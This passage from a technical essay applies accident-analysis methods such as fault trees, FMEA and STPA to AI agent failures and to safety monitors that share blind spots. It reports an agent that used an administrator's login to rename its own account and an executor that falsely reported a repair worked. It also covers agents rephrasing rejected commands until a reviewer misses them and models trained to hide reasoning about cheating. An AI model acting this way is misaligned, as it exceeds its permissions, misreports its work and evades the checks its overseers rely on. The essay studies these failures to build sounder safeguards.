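| Decision-making | it doesn't properly consider or choose between courses of action | it builds its own form for card details when Stripe's existing elements carry less security risk |
| Action execution | it carries out its actions improperly | it leaves out adequate error handling |

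As in their analysis of EchoLeak, the labels refer to observable flaws and don't imply a human-like mind. They help suggest hypotheses, and the four functions may not match an agent's behavior perfectly. In Hollnagel's terms, the errors are defined as phenotypes but named as genotypes. The labels work well enough when each function produces a different flaw, as in the payment example. But if an analyst knows only that the billing code is missing, the label is as uncertain as the origin of Reason's omitted steps. The assistant could have overlooked the word "subscription", misunderstood it, decided to leave billing for later, or planned the code and then not written it.

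### The renamed account by factor

The three kinds of factor cover the renamed-account run without much strain, although the support for each entry varies a lot.

| Factor | In the run | Support in the published record |
|---|---|---|
| System: harness | no rule cut the wait short | clear |
| System: training | may have left the model inclined to improvise | none |
| Contextual: task | no list of permitted actions | clear |
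| Contextual: tools | an administrator's login | clear |
| Contextual: information | a directory with two people called Alex Turner | clear, but it may not have misled the agent |
| Cognitive: observation | the agent missed the duplicate entry or the message header | plausible, since it reacted to neither |
| Cognitive: understanding | it took the question as delivered to Alex | good, since it said 81 times that it was waiting for him |
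| Cognitive: decision-making | it chose to rename its account | clear that it did so, but not why |
| Cognitive: action execution | it sent a message for Alex to Mike Chen | fairly good, because of the greeting |

The clearest entries are conditions that a harness engineer or an administrator could have changed in advance. Capturing them is the main advantage of a layered model over Reason's three questions, which would lead the analyst straight to the agent's intentions.

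The cognitive labels overlap even within the published list. Ezell and colleagues put failing to notice relevant information under observation and failing to respond to tool feedback under action execution. The uncorrected message fits either category, because its header was both relevant information and feedback from the chat tool.

A layered model can also make the entries look more connected than the evidence supports. Hopkins explains that in the Swiss cheese model each failed safeguard is necessary for the accident and none is sufficient. The administrator's login was necessary for the renaming, but perhaps not for the misdirected message and the wait. The run contains two failures, an unauthorized change and an unfinished job, and an analyst should probably draw a separate path for each.

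### Prompts, training and the missing managers

A system prompt looks like a form of supervision, since someone other than the agent writes it beforehand and it guides the work. A bad system prompt can also misdirect an agent, much as a bad supervisor's instruction could misdirect a worker. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

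Half of the supervision categories in HFACS don't apply to a prompt, because they require a supervisor who fails to correct a known problem or willfully breaks a rule. The prompt is closer to a set of written orders. The supervisors are the people who write it and watch the results, along with any part of the harness that can interrupt a run. In a multi-agent system, the orchestrator also supervises fairly literally, because it assigns tasks and receives reports. An analyst then has to classify its errors both as unsafe acts and as poor supervision of the other agents.

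Training resembles an organizational influence in that one choice can affect thousands of later acts. Ezell and colleagues write that system factors can be responsible for whole classes of incidents. However, an airline's budget affects how a pilot works, whereas a model's training determines what the model can do and tends to do. HFACS covers inadequate training for a pilot, but it has no category for the text a developer uses to train a model. Developers choose that text and attackers can plant false examples in it, which has no close equivalent in a pilot's upbringing, so poisoned training data needs a new category.

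The better counterpart to an airline is the company that develops or deploys the agent, but the adaptation mostly leaves companies out. Its system factors cover only the product's data, learning methods, prompt and harness. In the GPT-4o case, an investigator would also want to know how OpenAI tested the combined changes and who approved the release. Ezell and colleagues say investigators may add factors to their list, but it has no heading for deadlines, staffing or incentives.

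*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers most need to examine these causes. It describes how business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in the 737 MAX, and it finds similar conditions in the technology industry, including relentless rush and a culture of "no bad news". The omission could also bias investigations. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, the assumptions built into an accident model shape the analysis and its results. Investigators who work from a list that omits management will probably find few managerial causes. The simplest fix would be to restore the top level of HFACS above the system factors.

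Some of the preconditions transfer to agents better than others. Poor crew coordination closely resembles the faulty handoffs that Wang and colleagues found between agents. In 1972 an airliner crashed in the Everglades because its crew were busy with a burnt-out indicator light and nobody was monitoring the altitude. A team of agents could easily divide its work just as badly. Physical and mental limitations also apply to agents when a task demands more than a model can do.

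The HFACS category for fatigue and crew rest doesn't fit agents. HFACS treats a pilot who breaks the rest rules as unready for duty, but an agent starts each new run with the same weights, regardless of how many runs came before. The closest equivalent to tiredness is the drop in accuracy that Sinha and colleagues found when a model's history filled up with errors. Limiting working hours wouldn't help with that, but a harness can clear the history instantly.

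### Whether the four functions separate

The levels of HFACS correspond to different people. A pilot, a scheduler and a finance director act at different times and leave different records, so an investigator can question them separately. The four cognitive functions are not separated this way in a language model, which produces its reading of the input, its reasoning and its tool call through the same process of generating text.

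The log helps at the two ends of that process. It can show whether a fact reached the model. If the harness dropped the fact, the agent had nothing to observe and the fault lies in the system. At the other end, a badly formed tool call after a correct plan is good evidence of an execution failure. Between these points, an analyst has little evidence except the reasoning trace, which may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Wang and colleagues avoided having to draw one of the boundaries by using a single category, "integration", for observations that an agent misread or dropped.

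An investigator with access to the model could also rerun it from just before the error, giving it more help each time. In the renamed-account run, the first rerun could repeat the message header at the end of the input. The second could add that Alex therefore hadn't received the question, and the third could add that the agent should now write to Alex. If the agent recovers in the first rerun, it probably hadn't used the header. If it recovers only in the second, it probably hadn't understood what the header meant. If it recovers only in the third, the error was in the decision, and if it still fails, the error was in execution.

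This would give each label a definition that doesn't depend on the trace. The labels would describe what kind of help the agent needed, but they wouldn't show that it has four separate faculties. The reruns would also need a control with neutral text of the same length, like the one Serval used.

### What investigators can see

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, write that accident investigation answers three questions: what happened, why it happened, and what would prevent it from happening again. Air investigators can use flight recorders and interviews, and they keep their work separate from assigning blame so that staff will speak openly. Winfield and colleagues imagine a care robot that fails to call for help when an elderly person collapses, leaving the family to depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn why.

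Agents leave much better records than most robots or people, provided that someone keeps them and shares them. Ezell and colleagues list the information that bears on each kind of factor:

| Factor | Information needed |
|---|---|
| System only | system prompts, logs from harness components, system documentation and change logs, system artifacts such as harness code |
| Contextual only | user prompts, external information such as web pages, and details of each tool: its version, permitted actions, instructions, access requirements, stored data, state and errors |
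| All three, including cognitive errors | reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, log metadata such as timestamps; also model settings and access to the model, mainly for reconstructing the incident |

The list includes too little evidence for cognitive errors. It counts user prompts and external information only as evidence of contextual factors, but an analyst can't tell that an agent overlooked something without knowing what was in its input. The model's full input should also count as evidence of observation and understanding.

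Providers can also delete the evidence before an investigation begins. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. An investigation that began two months after an incident might have had no trajectory to read.

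Public databases contain much less, because the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draw on news articles, which rarely include logs or system details. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, tried to infer technical causes from such reports. Annotators first identified the system's goal, which the reports nearly always made clear. They then looked up earlier incidents with the same goal and used the labels on those incidents, along with expert knowledge, to infer the likely technology and cause.

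They had annotated 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, with an average of 3.8 technical causes each. They marked 51% of all their labels as only "potential". Since the goals were usually certain, the uncertain share among the causes was probably higher. The method is a sensible way to form a hypothesis about one incident, but counts of causes would partly repeat the annotators' earlier guesses. Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot that insulted minorities, an incident the database attributes to "distributional bias". That label can't show whether, for example, the developer gave poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers. These databases can show which harms and industries appear in the news but can't support claims about how often each cause occurs.

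Reporting laws could eventually provide better data. As of August 2025, the EU's AI Act required providers of AI systems with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and the third draft of its code of practice asked for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The EU hadn't yet specified how to carry out that analysis or what information to base it on.

Published HFACS codings of AI incidents are hard to find, if any exist. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, trained a small language model to assign HFACS categories to aviation accidents, which is nearly the reverse. So the case for or against using HFACS on agents rests almost entirely on arguments like those above rather than on data.

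### Whether the holes are random

Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, says that the holes open and close at random and that harm occurs when they line up. Leveson (2011) objects that the model assumes independent barriers and some randomness in how the holes align. Kroll and colleagues also criticize it as an older model that assumes random failure. In their view, safety depends on how the parts of a system interact, and many accidents happen when every part works as intended.

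The assumption that safeguards fail independently matters most when people use the layered model to calculate the probability of an accident. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times, they all fail together once in a million times. If one cause disables all three, they could fail together as often as once in 100 times. Kroll and colleagues warn that multiplying small probabilities in this way gives organizations a false sense of control.

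Defenders reply that Reason never offered a calculation. Larouzee and Le Coze value the model as a picture that people from different professions can share, and they quote Reason's admission that no experiment could refute it and that he hadn't intended it as that kind of scientific model. Hopkins adds that real barriers are often not independent of one another, but he doesn't blame the model for that. He attributes major accidents to safeguards that were supposed to be in place but weren't, usually for organizational reasons, rather than to extraordinary bad luck.

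The reply defends Reason well, since one latent condition, such as a cut in the maintenance budget, can obviously open several holes. It defends the picture less well. When Perneger surveyed health professionals who were comfortable with the model, only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes, and about half misread the arrow that passes through them. The picture also can't be shown to fit agents, because an analyst could draw any failure as a row of holes. The specific lists in HFACS and in the adaptation for agents are more useful because a case may not fit them.

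Dependence between safeguards is a particular concern with agents. Hopkins contrasts the Swiss cheese model with a row of dominoes, in which the first fall brings down the rest. An agent's run can be closer to the dominoes, because a false statement stays in the history and can mislead every later step, including a check. In the Matplotlib case, HyperAgent's planner relied on the executor's report that the repair worked, so it was not the independent second layer of review it seemed to be. Researchers can measure how often such safeguards fail together. Until then, an analyst who divides an agent's safeguards into layers can at least record which language model and which text each one relies on.

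## Fault trees and failure-mode tables

Engineers can't use the Swiss cheese model to calculate how often a set of safeguards all fail at once. Those who need that number usually draw a fault tree, and many also fill in a failure-mode table to find the failures worth considering. Engineers developed both methods for hardware. The usual fault-tree calculation assumes that safeguards fail independently, which is often badly wrong for AI agents.

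### From the top event down

A fault tree starts with one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works down to its causes. At each level the analyst asks what could directly produce the event above. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur together. For example, a hospital ward goes dark if its wiring fails, or if the mains supply and the backup generator both fail. The analyst stops at basic events, which aren't worth dividing further.

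Minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event. *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* describes them as the qualitative result of the method. The ward's fault tree has two: {wiring} and {mains, generator}. A cut set with one event is a single point of failure.

To get a probability, the analyst multiplies the failure probabilities within each cut set and adds the results. Suppose that on a given night the wiring fails with probability 0.1%, the mains with 2% and the generator with 5%. The probability that the ward goes dark is about 0.1% + (2% × 5%) = 0.2%. The sum slightly overcounts nights when both cut sets occur, which hardly matters at such low probabilities. But the multiplication assumes that failures are independent, so a flood that stops both the mains and the generator could make the answer wrong by a large factor. Tolo and Andrews (2024),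 in *Fault Tree Analysis Including Component Dependencies*, call this assumption the most critical limitation of traditional fault trees.

NASA was slow to adopt these calculations for a different reason. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), an early estimate of the chance of sending astronauts to the moon and returning them safely was unacceptably low. This discouraged NASA from doing more such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986. In the meantime, it relied on qualitative methods, mainly failure mode and effects analysis.

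### From a single failure up

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, starting from the parts of a system. The analyst lists the ways each part can fail (its failure modes) and records the cause and effect of each. Many engineers then rate every mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, with a high detection score for failures that are hard to notice. They multiply the ratings to set priorities. The product is a crude measure, since a rare disaster rated 9 × 2 × 8 gets the same 144 as a frequent nuisance rated 3 × 6 × 8.

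An FMEA of the renamed-account run might contain these rows:

| Mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent changes a user record | administrator's login; reason for the choice unknown | two people called Alex Turner in the directory | moderate | unknown | hard: nothing checked the change |
| Agent messages the wrong colleague | unknown | Alex never receives the question | minor by itself | unknown | easy in principle: the header showed the recipient |
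| Agent waits indefinitely | no limit in the harness | the task stays unfinished | serious for the task | unknown | easy in principle: 81 similar turns |

The severity ratings are rough judgments, and one log can't supply an occurrence rating at all.

An FMEA covers one failure at a time, and Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that engineers can't combine FMEAs to make a fault tree. In this run, the misdirected message stopped the work only because the agent also missed the header and the harness didn't limit the wait. A fault tree can represent that combination. The analyst must choose a top event for each tree, so the run's two failures need separate trees. The cut set is {agent renames account, login permits it} for the false name and {wrong recipient, agent misses the header, no limit on waiting} for the unfinished task.

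The login and the missing limit were fixed features of the setup, so each had a probability of 1, and the probability of each top event depended only on the agent's behavior. An ordinary login would have changed one of the two fixed probabilities from 1 to 0.

### A shared misreading

The following figures are illustrative. A company lets an agent run commands on its servers. A second language model reviews each command, and a human approver checks whatever the reviewer passes. The top event is that a harmful command runs, which requires three things to go wrong:

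- the agent issues a harmful command on 2% of tasks
- the reviewer misses 10% of these
- the approver misses 20% of those left.

If the failures are independent, the probability is 2% × 10% × 20% = 0.04%, or one task in 2,500.

Now suppose that 30% of the harmful commands come from a misreading that the reviewer shares. For instance, both models might take "clean up the old backups" as permission to delete every backup. The reviewer always passes these commands but still misses only 10% of the others, so its overall miss rate is

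(0.30 × 1) + (0.70 × 0.10) = 0.37

The probability of the top event becomes 2% × 37% × 20% = 0.148%, which is 3.7 times higher. Redrawing the tree with the shared cause as a basic event gives two cut sets:

| Cut set | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Shared misreading; approver misses it | 0.6% × 20% | 0.120% |
| Other harmful command; reviewer misses it; approver misses it | 1.4% × 10% × 20% | 0.028% |

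The reviewer no longer appears in the cut set that accounts for about four-fifths of the risk. If the company improved the reviewer so that it missed 1% of the other harmful commands, the total would fall only to 0.123%. Under the original tree, the same improvement would have reduced the calculated risk tenfold.

Multiplying the rates gives the exact answer, with or without independence, if each rate comes from the cases that actually reach that safeguard. The product can be wrong when a company measures its reviewer on other cases, such as errors that testers planted. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the maker's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. In the example, the ratio is 37% / 10% = 3.7.

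Ghanem also gives the general formula. Let b(x) be the chance that the maker introduces a flaw on task x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it. If nothing else links the two, the chance that a flaw escapes is

E[b(x) t(x)] = E[b(x)] E[t(x)] + Cov(b(x), t(x))

where E is the average over tasks. The covariance is positive when the checker tends to fail on the same tasks as the maker. This can happen with no contact between them, simply because some tasks are hard for both.

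The approver's 20% needs the same scrutiny. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. With the shared misreading, 81% of the harmful commands that reach the approver are ones the reviewer was certain to pass. If the approver accepted all of those because the reviewer had passed them, the probability of the top event would be 0.628%, almost 16 times the original estimate.

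### The beta factor

Safety engineers call one cause that defeats several safeguards a common-cause failure. A simple way to model it is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting every redundant copy. For n copies that each fail with probability q,

P(all fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of harmful commands, and β is the fraction of each reviewer's misses that all reviewers share. With β = 0, all three miss 0.1% of harmful commands. With β = 0.3, all three miss about 3%. Adding a fourth or fifth reviewer would reduce only the chance that independent misses coincide, so the rate could never fall below 3%.

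*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for components with unequal failure rates, in which the shared part is a fraction of the most reliable component's failure probability. In the worked example, the agent's 2% is lower than the reviewer's 10%, so a fraction of 30% again gives a shared failure on 0.6% of tasks. The top event's probability is then 0.146%, slightly below 0.148% because the reviewer's 10% now includes the failures it shares with the agent.

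They tested the approach by having three models read hazard codes from saved web pages about nine chemicals. Each model did this ten times per chemical, and a program kept every code that a majority of the models reported. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 of 87, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 90. The majority vote failed once and masked 36 of the 37 individual failures, but it didn't clearly beat using GPT-5-mini alone.

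The single failure came from the voting program. One model's call had failed with a server error, so the program required the other two to agree, and one of them had left out a code. Tunctürk and colleagues' formula doesn't cover this two-model fallback, but it does have a separate term for failures of the voter itself:

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v)Φ

where v is the chance that the voter fails and Φ the chance that at least two models do. If v is 5%, no number of extra models can bring the system's failure rate below 5%.

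All the failures came from four substances, so the sample is too small to show much about shared causes. In their version of the beta factor, even a shared fraction of 100% barely changed the results, because GPT-5-mini hardly ever failed. But two weaker models with the same blind spot could still outvote GPT-5-mini, and the formula has no term for a cause that affects only those two.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

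It is often reasonable to assume that parts that wear out physically fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that the success of redundancy in such parts doesn't immediately carry over to software, where the faults are in the design. Engineers were still attracted to N-version programming, a form of redundancy in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voter takes the majority answer.

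*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar reflections showed a threat that called for launching an interceptor, and they did not discuss the programs with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But several programs failed on the same input substantially more often than independence predicted, and in some cases eight failed together.

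Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. They noted that redundant hardware can also fail together, citing an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

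Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the same specification. They combined five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. This ratio is also 3.7, by coincidence. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs from different harnesses and in different languages.

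Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, when Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible groups. This overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one very poor program caused 56% of the individual failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting mainly protects a team that can't tell in advance which of its programs is bad.

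### Twelve models on 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the same effect on a much wider range of tasks. They gave 12 models 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three prompt styles and five samples per combination. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, as a team would before deploying a program.

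For a pair of programs i and j that fail F_i and F_j of the T tests on a problem, the expected number of shared failures under independence is

E_ij = F_i F_j / T

If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, they would share one failure on average by chance. Nogueira and colleagues subtract this expected number from the observed number and divide by the standard deviation. If the two programs shared four failures, the score would be about 3.6. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce.

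The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than they would if they were independent. Part of this overlap may be because some tests are harder than others, which the formula doesn't account for. Even so, a vote among the programs is no more reliable, because it still fails on any hard test that most of them fail.

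They then simulated majority voting, counting a program or group as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. They estimated that three programs achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have produced, and five achieved 44%. This implies that five programs with independent failures would have reached roughly 0.95. The starting value of 0.88 is hard to reconcile with their report that only about 68% of the retained programs passed every test, so the absolute levels deserve some caution.

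Different failure patterns didn't necessarily mean different causes. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 distinct patterns, but most had the same underlying fault, which was to use overall quantities such as the size of a grid and ignore how the values were arranged in it. An engineer who saw only the test results would have overestimated how diverse the programs were.

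### Models that choose the same wrong answer

A reviewer shares an agent's error if it finds the wrong answer convincing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a separate set of 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

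They also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever both had made the same mistake. This is the same failure as the shared misreading in the worked example, and it occurred between models from different companies as well as between models from the same one.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after accounting for shared developers. Nogueira and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with stronger models failing in more distinctive ways. The studies measure different things, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. Mistakes in the official answers could also explain part of Kim's result, because accurate models would agree on correct answers that were marked wrong. It therefore isn't clear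 whether better models will make safeguards more or less independent. Most of the models in these studies are also well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

### How much mixing models helps

Using different models seems to help, but not nearly enough to justify multiplying their failure rates. In the voting simulations, five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the gain that independent failures would give, compared with 44% for groups that mixed models. The best pairing, GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, reached 69%. Mixing programming languages helped less than mixing models, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

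*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a controlled test of 6,000 tasks, in each of which one agent passed its work to another and a program with fixed rules scored both. When both agents used the model mistral-small-24b, one failed 39.4% of the tasks and the other failed 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Both agents failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one did.

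Replacing the second model reduced that overlap to 74% with another model from the same company and 79% with one from a different company. If the agents had failed independently at the same rates, their failures would have overlapped in only 23% to 28% of such tasks. The 74% makes the same-company replacement look better than it was, because that model was weaker and often failed alone. After correcting for this, Bhardwaj and colleagues found no reliable benefit from using a different company's model rather than a different model from the same company. Some of the overlap could come from the handoff, since a bad result from one agent makes the next agent's work harder. But the researchers saw a similar pattern when the agents worked separately on the same task.

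A team choosing between a vote and a single model should first test its best model alone. No combination in Nogueira and colleagues' study beat GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 by itself. This advice doesn't apply to a reviewer that can only block commands. Weak models can outvote a strong one, but an extra reviewer with a veto can't cause a harmful command to pass unless it changes how someone else behaves. The extra reviewer adds delay and false alarms, but a mediocre one that misses different harmful commands than the others may still be worth adding, even where a mediocre voter isn't.

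### Open lists, changing rates and safeguards that alter behavior

Even with good data on shared causes, fault trees and FMEA make other assumptions that fit agents poorly. One is that the analyst can list the ways a component fails. A valve can stick open, stick closed or leak, but an agent that can run any shell command has no comparable list. Few analysts would have listed "takes a colleague's name". They might have listed "changes a record without permission", which covers the case and still points to a remedy, but the frequency of such a broad category is hard to estimate. Neither method easily handles accidents in which every component works as designed, the problem that Leveson's control-based analysis addresses.

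The list can also focus on the wrong failures. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, planted accounting errors in documents and gave them to an early-stage auditing system. Their monitors couldn't distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together obscured the effects of the planted errors. An FMEA that listed only accounting errors would have missed the main problem.

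A fault tree also needs stable probabilities. In the chemical-hazard test, Qwen2.5-VL-3B made no errors on substances with one hazard code but failed 43% of runs on substances with several. The same model's overall failure rate would be 34% if substances with several codes made up 80% of the work, and 17% if they made up 40%. The rate can also change within a run. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors made later ones more likely.

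The assumption that causes don't respond to safeguards is harder to repair. Installing an alarm doesn't change how a generator fails, but when a reviewer rejects an agent's command, the rejection usually goes into the agent's input, and the agent may rephrase the command and try again. If the reviewer has a 10% chance of missing the problem each time and the agent makes up to five attempts, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. Training can have a similar effect over a longer period, as in the experiments where penalizing models for reasoning about cheating taught them to hide it. Limiting retries would deal with the first problem, but the second would require the company to keep measuring the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's current behavior.

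### An FMEA for agents

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt FMEA to agents by assigning each failure mode to one or more of four levels: technical components (level 1), the agent's operating loop (2), its conduct (3), and the network of agents and its governance (4). Their table has 12 modes, including these:

| Failure mode | Level | Typical causes | Warning signs | Controls |
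|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 2–3 | vague procedure, excess permissions, mistaken target, no way to undo | action outside scope, attempted destructive command | minimal permissions, independent gate, confirmation, rollback |
| Tool or environment failure | 1–2 | timeouts, changed interfaces | more tool errors, longer runs | health monitoring, automatic cutoffs |
| Poisoned or outdated memory | 2 | no expiry, unresolved contradictions | repeated unsupported claims | filtering, expiry, records of deletions |
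| Information lost between agents | 4 | summaries, unstructured messages | critical facts missing after a handoff | structured handoffs, source excerpts |

The "unsafe action" row fits the renamed account well. The agent had excess permissions and a vague specification, and an independent gate could have stopped the change. The misdirected message also belongs in this row, because its target was mistaken. The endless wait is a level 2 failure, in which the agent asks for help too late or never.

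Pan and colleagues say that engineers must reinterpret several familiar terms. The function under test includes tool calls, retrieval and coordination as well as the final answer. Stress can mean a paraphrased request or corrupted memory. A repair may mean retraining the model or tightening a permission, and engineers may measure use in task-hours or tool calls. Pan and colleagues also count a handoff to a person as a success when the agent recognizes that its reasoning is incomplete.

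One of their more debatable choices is to count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning trace behind it is invalid. They acknowledge that a model may compose the trace after reaching the answer, so an analyst could record a failure in the explanation when the process that produced the answer was sound.

Their table omits the ratings for severity, occurrence and detection. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a failure mode is a way a system can fail, and that it becomes a risk only when someone adds its probability and severity. So the table can help an engineer look for missing controls, but not decide which one to add first. The omission is understandable, since Pan and colleagues warn that incident reports rarely include how much a system was used, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

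Boston and colleagues rated failures but replaced the detection rating with one for exposure, which is how widely and for how long a failure has effects. Their rules sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking. This shows that ratings can cut the workload, but the test used synthetic documents, so it can't show whether the rules would send the right findings to people in practice.

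Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of agents unless there is evidence that the agents fail independently. They add that such evidence is no longer valid once the model, the documents it searches or its tools change. An agent's developer may therefore have to collect failure data again after the next update, whereas an aircraft engineer can use a part's failure record for years.

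### The tree as a map

The worked example's figure of 0.04% depends on an assumption about independence. Without that assumption, the probability of the top event could be anywhere from 0 to 2% if the agent issues a harmful command on 2% of tasks and we otherwise know only how often the reviewer and approver fail on average.

Measuring how often components succeed together narrows the range. For a group of four agents, Bhardwaj and colleagues could guarantee a joint success rate of only 25%, at a 95% confidence level, from data on single agents and pairs. Adding data on groups of three raised the guarantee to 41%, and the observed rate was 53%. This works for common failures, but at a rate of 0.04%, a test of 6,000 tasks would produce only two or three top events. For much rarer events, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software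 Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at all.

The structure of the tree remains useful when nobody can fill in its probabilities. An engineer can write the likely shared causes under each safeguard and look for any that appear more than once. Ghanem's list of what two roles can share includes training data, the underlying model, the developer's training methods, prompts and tools, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Applied to the server example, it gives a map like this:

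| Safeguard | What it may share with the agent | What could get past both |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer using the same model | nearly everything except the prompt | a misreading typical of that model |
| Reviewer using a different model | much of the training data, the task description | a common misconception or an ambiguous instruction |
| Human who sees the reviewer's verdict | the reviewer's account of the command | a confident but wrong approval |
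| Fixed permission rule | the specification | a harmful command that nobody thought to prohibit |

The map suggests adding a permission rule before adding a third model, because the rule doesn't depend on any model's reading of the command. It also suggests showing the approver the command before the reviewer's verdict. Neither recommendation depends on whether the shared fraction is 10% or 50%.

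The same exercise exposes weaknesses in the directory rule, recipient check and waiting limit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the renamed account. All three can be ordinary code, so they would still run if the model misread something. But the recipient check needs a source for who should receive the message. If it relies on the agent's own text, it would catch "Hi Alex" in a message to Mike Chen, but not a message from an agent that had wrongly decided to ask Mike. If the harness runs all three controls, an agent with permission to edit the harness's settings could disable them together, so the tree should include that permission as a cause under each control.

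## Unsafe control actions

Fault trees and failure-mode tables both start from parts that can fail, but some accidents happen while every part does what its designers specified. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on hazard analysis, give the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs, the leg sensors produced false signals, as expected for sensors of that kind. The software registered the signals as a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 meters above the surface. The software met its requirements, which didn't mention the false signals.

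Leveson concludes from such cases that accidents result from inadequate control. This is the central idea of Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, safety means keeping a system within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A broken part can cause a loss of control, but so can poor requirements, missing information and conflicting commands.

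Kroll and colleagues describe an AI system in US health care that did harm in this way. It helped decide which patients got extra care, using past spending to estimate how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the system underestimated Black patients' needs, and predicting spending more accurately would not have fixed this.

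### The control loop

STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands, called control actions, to a controlled process and receives feedback about the result. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is its representation of the controlled process's state. A thermostat's process model is a single number, the room temperature. If someone puts a lamp next to the thermostat, that number is too high and the heating stays off in a cold room.

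People have process models too, usually called mental models, and poor feedback can distort them. Leveson and Thomas report that pilots kept breaking the pedals in a flight simulator at the University of Graz, although the same pedals held up in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops. The simulator left out this movement, so the pilots pressed the brakes harder and for longer. The better remedy was to add the missing feedback, though an engineer looking only at the broken part would have ordered stronger pedals.

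Control loops can form a hierarchy. Air traffic control directs a flight crew, the crew directs the aircraft's automation, and the automation operates the brakes. The crew and the automation are each both a controller and a controlled process.

### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous control before an accident. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps.

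1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system, such as an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. "Brake failure" is a possible cause and belongs in a later step.
2. **Model the control structure.** They draw the controllers, commands, controlled processes and feedback.
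3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** They take each command in turn and ask when it would lead to a hazard.
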